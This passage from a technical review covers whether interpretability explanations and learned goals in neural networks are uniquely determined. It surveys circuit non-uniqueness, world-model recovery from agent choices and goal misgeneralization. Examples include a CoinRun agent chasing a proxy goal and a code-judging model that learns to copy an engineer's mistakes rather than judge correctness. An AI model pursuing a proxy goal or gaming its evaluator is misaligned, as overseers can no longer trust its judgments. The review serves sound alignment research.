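Nelson and colleagues describe the linear agreement between the language models as excellent, which seems generous because the linear map removes only about 40% of the mismatch left after matching coordinates, compared with about 80% for the masked autoencoders. They also fitted and scored the maps on the same data, which makes every match look better than it is. A stricter test would fit the map on half of the inputs and score it on the other half. Repeating this with the pairing between the two networks shuffled would show how much agreement a flexible map can produce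 by chance.

ICA can also recover the true latents under stronger assumptions: the latents are independent and non-normal, the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. On four sets of images with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average score for modularity (how far each coordinate encodes a single factor) from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialized method scored 0.59. On the one set made of real photographs, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, and a specialized method reached 0.51. These are best-case scores, because the training settings were chosen using the known factors.

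They then applied ICA to a large microscopy model, to separate the effects of switching off genes from differences between laboratory plates. They trained a classifier to tell altered cells from untreated ones and tested it on plates left out of training. For the gene MTOR, it scored 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after rescaling and 0.705 after ICA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a random rotation in place of ICA, it scored 0.679. The ICA axes are evidently more useful than arbitrary ones, but as with the brain recordings, that doesn't make them the true latents.

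### From next-token prediction to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a structural claim about language models. They assume that discrete concepts, such as a text's topic or language, generate both the text so far and the next token. If c₁, c₂, … are all the possible combinations of concept values, their theorem gives the last hidden layer as approximately

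f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

The proof starts from the same log ratios as the inner-product theorem but compares the network with the assumed source of the text instead of a second network.

The formula may explain why linear classifiers can often recover concepts from a network. If a text is French with probability 0.9 and English with probability 0.1, the log odds are log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2, a weighted sum of two entries in the list. But the matrix A may not preserve those entries. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical hidden layer, so A must discard most of the list. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can recover a given concept.

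Its conditions are also in tension, because the text and the next token together must nearly determine all the concepts, while the individual tokens used in the proof must carry little information about them. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families. Such results can show that a concept is linearly readable from a network's activations. But the activations can't confirm that the concept is one of the variables that generated the text, because that depends on the assumed model of how people write.

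## Testing whether an explanation of a network's internals is unique

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network as a simpler algorithm with a few meaningful steps, and to find where in the network each step happens. They can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and observe the effect on the output. Even with this full access, the evidence may support more than one explanation.

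A tiny network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The neurons are h₁ = 2A + B and h₂ = A + 2B, and the output is |h₁ − h₂|.

| Inputs A, B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On one account, h₁ represents whether at least one input is on (above 0.5 means yes), h₂ represents whether both are on (above 2.5 means yes), and the output is "at least one but not both". A second account swaps the roles of the two neurons. Both accounts fit every row of the table, so we can't choose between them by observation alone.

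We can test both accounts by running the network on (0, 1) with h₁ replaced by its value from (1, 0). Under both accounts, the output should stay at 1, because "either" and "both" have the same values for these two inputs. The actual output is |2 − 2| = 0, so both accounts are wrong about how the network computes XOR.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation that passes the field's own tests. They used networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. One of them computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it had four kinds of non-uniqueness:

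| What might be unique | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit (the part of the network that does the work) | The circuit computes XOR perfectly on its own | 85 circuits pass |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Every neuron's activations match a logic gate | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Edits change the output as the algorithm predicts | Both of the algorithms tested pass |
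| The algorithm's location | Same | 159 placements pass, across the two algorithms |

The tests in the last two rows use the kind of edit that refuted both accounts of the tiny network, so many explanations can pass even this stricter test. The count of circuits overstates their variety, because two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection. But this way of counting doesn't explain how two algorithms with different intermediate steps could both pass.

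When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

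### Matching any network to any algorithm

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert back, and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these edits after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

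Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if any alignment map is allowed. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
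- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then fits the network perfectly under some alignment map. The proof builds the map layer by layer:

1. Choose new coordinates so that each coordinate, by itself, has a different value for every activation state that can arise before the layer is edited. There are enough real numbers to do this because the states can be listed.
2. Each coordinate is now a complete record of the state, so anyone can look up any of the algorithm's variables from it. Assign one coordinate to each variable.
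3. An edit combines a coordinate from one input with the other coordinates from another. If this combination never arises without an edit, the map is still free to send it anywhere.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the edit. Send the combination to an unused activation state from which the rest of the network gives that answer.

In the tiny network, suppose we start from (0, 1) and copy the variable "either" from (0, 0), which changes the algorithm's answer to 0. The map can send this combination to h₁ = h₂ = 5. No input produces these values, but the rest of the network turns them into 0. The map works like a lookup table that already contains the right answers, so we learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score.

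Trained maps can come close to this in practice. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a standard test case in the field. The task is to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With flexible non-linear maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

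### What linear maps restore

A linear map uses one matrix for every edit, so it can't send each edited combination wherever the algorithm requires. This means an algorithm can fail the test, so passing it is informative. In the largest language model tested (410 million parameters), the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training. The most flexible non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before the model had learned anything.

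Allowing only linear maps doesn't make the explanation unique, because Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements using only groups of individual neurons, without any change of coordinates. The restriction also assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it only when there is reason to believe that it does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest a source for such a reason. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map gives control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child judges whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two judgments agree, we expect the child to be able to do the same task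 with arrows. A map that depends on features unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions, so correctly predicting new cases is evidence for a restriction on maps.

Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks encode some this way. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the learned maps did well on ordinary held-out examples but failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, so the choice of new cases matters.

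### Circuits and neuron groups in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but three studies from 2026 show that the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each always ranks the right name above the wrong one when all other connections are set to zero. They also found a circuit of just three connections, and could still find other good circuits after removing any one of the three.

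This shows that a circuit's ability to perform the task in isolation doesn't make it unique. It is weaker evidence that the intact network runs both circuits side by side. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes. Chen and colleagues still regard discovered circuits as meaningful, but consider each to be one valid account among many.

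In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied smaller groups exhaustively. A model should answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", the model's preference switched to "Simba". This worked for most questions of this type in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

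Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to switch the answer. For some of the questions where the whole group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it too. This happened on 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. It was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data. The study is small, and it could find alternative subsets only among the 12 neurons already selected.

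A separate experiment shows that comparing a group of neurons with random neurons is not a sufficient control. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and there is no sign that they carry information about Paris in particular. Researchers should therefore also test replacement activations from comparable inputs.

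The third study, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), tests whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the computation happens and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

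Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the layers named in the statement differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method does detect some real structure. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections and did the task at about chance level, so an analyst who checked performance first would reject them. The 73% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for careful analysts, but Mahale shows that a circuit reported under one set of choices needs to be checked under others.

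### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state three things with any claim about a network's internals: the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand), the edits they allow, and the equivalence class of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They also sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

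| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the edit works against new jailbreaks |
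| Counterfactual | For this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer for networks than for people, because researchers can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different drug. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, because later layers may compensate for the edit.

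Editing a group of components may be sufficient to change a behaviour, but calling the group "the mechanism" also implies that it is necessary and that no other group would have the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may not mean causally.

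### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, but a dictionary can do well on both and still combine several concepts in one direction.

Suppose a network represents "French" as (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1), and that every formal text in the data is French. Informal French texts then have the activation (1, 0), and formal texts have (1, 1). The true dictionary needs two directions for a formal text. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one for each kind of text, so it has a lower sparsity penalty. Adding its second direction to make an English reply more formal would also push the reply toward French.

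In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) get a guarantee by applying the idea to differences between pairs of texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. Subtraction cancels the shared concepts, so the method only has to separate the ones that change.

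The theorem assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the observed changes span all of these concepts. Under these assumptions, the concepts can be recovered up to a linear transformation. To recover each concept up to order and scale, the sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, and for any two concepts, some pairs of texts must differ in the first but not the second. A limit on the average number of non-zero coordinates then rules out mixing between concepts, much as the limits on edges from actions did.

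For example, the method can't separate sentiment from topic if they always change together. The theorem also sets the limit at the true average number of changes, which a researcher wouldn't normally know. In practice, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues replace the count with the sum of absolute values. Even when the guarantee holds, it shows only which concepts the activations encode, and researchers need interventions to test whether the network uses them.

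### When an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues note that one could judge explanations by whether they help predict and control behaviour. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by success on measurable tasks chosen to advance a larger goal.

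Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the larger goal. For example, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed.

How much uniqueness a researcher needs therefore depends on the purpose. If two separate neuron groups can each change an answer in a known setting, a researcher who only wants to change that answer can use either one. But a researcher who claims that disabling a circuit has removed a dangerous behaviour has to rule out other circuits that could still produce it.

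## Theorems about the variables and world models agents must have

Some theorems show what information an agent must contain, given what it can predict or achieve. They hold for any architecture, so nobody has to search a particular network for an explanation.

### Latents that two agents must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers? The answer depends on two conditions:

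- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. We can estimate it from either of two distant regions, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region adds almost nothing to what we know about those in the other.

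The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For the exact case, the proof takes three steps:

1. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. These two quantities are also always equal. Independent quantities that vary would sometimes differ, so neither can vary.
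3. Λ′ is therefore constant for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so his latent determines hers. The conditions are also necessary to guarantee this for every mediating latent Bob might use. He could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only by an invertible relabelling.

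The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where the majority is hard to predict.

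By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority, which is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The majority is not a natural latent, though, because even if we know that both batches had mostly heads, 900 heads in the first still predicts about 900 in the second. Knowing the bias makes the batches independent, but no finite batch determines the bias exactly. Rounding it makes it easier to work out from one batch but leaves the batches slightly dependent.

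The guarantee depends on substantial assumptions about both agents. They must divide the world into the same two observations, agree on the joint distribution of those observations, and each have a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the observations. They may disagree about everything else. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be, so researchers can't use it to work out where in Bob's network to look.

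Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are independent given that shared value. Two normally distributed test scores with a correlation of 0.5 have no exact natural latent. A common factor can mediate between them, but neither score determines it. Each half of a long test might nearly determine the factor. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. They give examples, such as the slowly changing part of a system that otherwise retains no information about its past, but don't estimate how common such latents are.

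### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from competence instead of prediction. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. By their theorem, the policy of such an agent (its rule for choosing actions) determines the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with an error of at most

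√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, or press the right button and then do the same with more than k openings. The first button it presses shows which outcome it is pursuing.

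| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

With ten pushes, an optimal robot switches to the left button at k = 3. The estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of pushes, which gives 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The estimate is less precise for a worse robot. With ten pushes and a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.15 to 0.35. With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the theorem limits the error to about 0.05. Ten pushes correspond to a goal depth of 21, because each push takes two subgoals and the button takes one.

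The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes the agent never chooses actions at random. The researcher supplies the list of states and actions, so the procedure recovers the probabilities that connect known variables, not the variables themselves. The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

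Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for all such goals does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability. An optimal policy for a single long-term goal also reveals little about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) derives that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, less than half a bit for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

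Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment of that size. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training experience rose from 500 to 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the procedure can work even when the theorem's assumption doesn't hold. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the test shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. It isn't evidence that agents built without such a model acquire one.

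The competence assumption is demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic agents that act only on the current state. It proves that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The original theorem still holds, since it needs competence only up to a fixed depth and its proof uses only a small set of goals. Lu and colleagues instead assume competence at goals that test one transition, and they bound the error for that transition to the order of 1/n plus δ. However, their certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's world model against a known probability but can't recover an unknown one.

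### The goal is an input

Richens and colleagues place their result alongside two older problems, each of which derives one of three things from the other two.

| Problem | Given | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| World-model recovery | Goal and policy | World model |

The theorem can't establish what an agent's goal is, because the derivation assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it received. Suppose the robot misreads its instructions and counts the pushes that fail to open the door. If the door opens 30% of the time, the robot switches buttons at k = 7, and the procedure returns an estimate of 0.65. A robot that counts openings correctly would make the same choices if the door opened 70% of the time. Someone who measured how often the door opens could tell the two robots apart,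 but they would be using a world model to infer the goal, which is inverse reinforcement learning.

Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, we can recover that model by asking the same questions, whether or not the model is accurate. This version also takes the agent's goals as given.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumptions that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that recovery still works for agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, a robot could toss a coin to choose its button on every bet and reveal nothing. With N pushes, the new error bound is

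√[ 2P(1 − P)L / N ] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ].

For the sticky door, with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, this comes to about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for such an agent. Each bet offers only two sequences, such as three openings in a row or five failures in a row, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

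The same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state. This is surprising, since every room in a building might look identical to the robot. The bound still holds because these goals have no time limit. The robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, so it needs to know only which button to press first. The goals also refer to true states, so the robot can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal robot would not need to know the probabilities.

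*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals about observations, where different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour. Good performance then doesn't determine the hidden transition probabilities, but it does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests it faces. Under further assumptions that rule out superfluous distinctions, any two agents whose performance approaches the optimum must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. This resembles statistical identifiability, with performance on a specified set of tasks in place of a shared training objective.

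For fully observed environments, Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals. The recovered probabilities are enough to predict what would follow if the agent took a given action, but generally not to infer what would have happened in a past case if it had acted differently.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

A recovered world model may not be enough to predict behaviour after the environment changes. Transition probabilities generally don't show whether one part of a state causes another part at the same moment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this knowledge to adapt to new environments, but not to pursue new goals in the old one.

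In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what observers can infer from an agent's past behaviour. They assume the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, and that observers can measure this utility. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the original environment.

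Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a blood pressure indicator Z equal to 1. Of these patients, all recover under treatment 1 and half recover under treatment 0. The AI then moves to patients who all take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The other 60% of the original patients had Z = 0, so the data don't show how people like them would respond with Z = 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data equally well.

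| Recovery rate if everyone has Z = 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Range that the data allow | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't rule out either choice. For a yes-or-no outcome and no other information about the patient, the general condition for ruling out decision d* is that some other decision d satisfies

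P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z),

where Y = 1 means recovery and the subscript shows which decision was taken. The left side is the worst possible result of d in the new environment, and the right side is the best possible result of d*. When the condition fails for every alternative, some model that fits the data would make d* the best choice.

Predictions improve when the new situation was common in the old data. If 80% of the original patients had Z = 1, with the same recovery rates among them, treatment 1 would cure at least 80% of the new group and treatment 0 at most 60%, so observers could rule out treatment 0. Evidence that the agent is grounded in several environments can also narrow the range. But if observers know only that the mechanism behind Z will change, not how, they can't rule out anything.

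Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the range. If the AI's predictions may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance), the advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55. The AI might also be maximizing its own concept of health instead of the measured recovery. If at least 90% of recovered patients count as healthy by that concept, at every blood pressure value and under either treatment, Bellot and colleagues put the lower limit at −0.64. Without any assumption about how the AI's concept relates to measured recovery, the limit drops to −1, the lowest possible value, so the prediction depends on knowing something about the agent's goal in advance.

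## Judging a claim that a network's goal is determined

Suppose a laboratory claims to know what a trained network is aiming at, because its training could have produced only one goal. Identifiability theory could support this claim through an argument with five premises:

1. The network has a goal variable, which sets which outcomes its behaviour is directed at.
2. That variable is a function of latents that an identifiability theorem covers.
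3. Training varied the candidate goals separately, so that pursuing one did not always mean pursuing another.
4. The remaining ambiguity preserves the ranking of outcomes.
5. Training came close enough to the optimum for the theorem's conclusion to hold approximately.

The theorems in premise 2 cover only latents, but a goal also depends on how much the network values each latent.

### The coin at the end of the level

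Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network usually ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

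As a simple model, let z₁ be 1 if the player reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let z₂ be the same for the end of the level. The network values an outcome at

w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂.

In training, z₁ always equals z₂, so the value is (w₁ + w₂)·z₁ and the data determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 10, all the networks in this table behave identically in training:

| w₁, w₂ | Coin and end together | Coin alone | End alone |
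|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −5, 15 | 10 | −5 | 15 |

The network in the last row would avoid a coin that lay anywhere else.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this problem in general terms in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. Suppose that pursuing the second goal in some new condition would give very poor results by the standard of the first. They prove that if a training method could return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the second goal in the new condition. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods favour some solutions over others.

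Moving the coin in a few levels makes the weights identifiable, but it can take a lot of data to estimate them. Suppose the coin's position is independent of the end in 2% of levels, and rescale z₁ and z₂ to have variance 1. Their correlation ρ is then 0.98. If we estimate the weights by regression from n measurements of value, with noise of variance 1, the standard error of each weight is

1 / √(n(1 − ρ²)).

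Estimating each weight with a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 samples if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, but about 10,100 if their correlation is 0.98. Only about 200 of those 10,100 come from levels where the coin and the end are separate. At that correlation, 400 samples are enough to give w₁ + w₂ a standard error of 0.05, but the standard error is 0.5 for w₁ − w₂, which determines whether the network goes for the coin or the end.

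In the actual experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. But a correlation below 1 is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner. The network kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

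Premise 5 has to be strict, because a score within 2% of the best possible doesn't rule out the wrong goal. In CoinRun, if 2% of coins are in random places, a network that always runs to the end and never picks up a coin on the way still averages 9.8 points out of 10.

### When more varied training selects the wrong goal

CoinRun's designers can separate candidate goals by moving the coin, but some goals are harder to separate. Friedl and colleagues imagine training a network to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the network may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two goals lead to different judgments only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

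Adding such code to the training data would not help if the same engineer labels it, because the labels would be wrong and the network would score higher by copying the engineer's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal for this feedback copies the evaluator. The data would then determine the goal, but it would be the wrong one. To select the right goal, the developers need some cases where they know the truth and the engineer's judgement is wrong.

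### How training settles weights that the data leave open

Even if the training data don't determine a network's weights, its design and training history may make them predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They had each network choose between pairs of objects and used its choices to fit a preference score for each object. The scores correctly predicted which object the network chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, although nothing in training required consistent preferences.

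In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value to a target by changing the underlying weights as little as possible. This projects the weights onto the hyperplane of weights that give the object its target value. The more salient a feature is, the more its value rises for a given change in its weight.

Suppose the target is 10, shape is twice as salient as colour, and all the weights start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives red a value of 2 and the cross shape a value of 8. If earlier training had given red a value of 10, the red cross would already be at its target, so the cross shape would stay at zero. Both results satisfy the training objective equally well. Brown and Young observed that values learned early persisted and held back the learning of new ones.

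Their model, fitted to networks trained in one stage, could predict the preferences of networks trained in two stages, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They also trained each network with only one random seed. Salience seems to depend on the setting too. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach yellow lines, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Anyone using such a model to predict a network's goal would need to calibrate it on similar networks.

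### Identifying a concept without its weight

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a network's activations encode z₁ and z₂ separately. This could be true even of a network trained on the original CoinRun levels, if it had first learned from other images in which coins and walls appear apart. Every row of the table of weights would still be possible. A network needs to recognize coins whether it collects or avoids them, so we can infer nothing about w₁ from even a perfect coin detector inside the network.

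Premise 4 is also harder to meet when a goal combines several latents. Componentwise recovery preserves the ranking of outcomes on each latent, once we know whether the learned coordinate rises or falls with that latent, but it doesn't preserve the trade-off between two latents. Suppose a network values the sum of two latents, and compare the outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 3). The second is better, because its sum is 3 and the first's is 2. If the learned coordinates are the cube of the first latent and the second latent unchanged, adding them gives 8 for the first outcome and 3 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

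Researchers can learn about the weights of a finished network by testing it in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. The results support a narrower claim than the laboratory's, because they apply to one network and not to every network that the same training could produce. In CoinRun, such tests suggest that w₂ is much larger than w₁. But w₁ may not be zero, because the network missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible.

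A network might also fail to reach the coin because it lacks skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two checks for similar tasks. On levels where the true goal and the proxy agree, performance was high in two of the environments under every training method. The researchers also scored each network on the proxy goal in levels where the two goals differ, without training on that score. The results suggested that networks that did badly on the true goal still had the skill to pursue the proxy.

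### Whether there is a single goal variable

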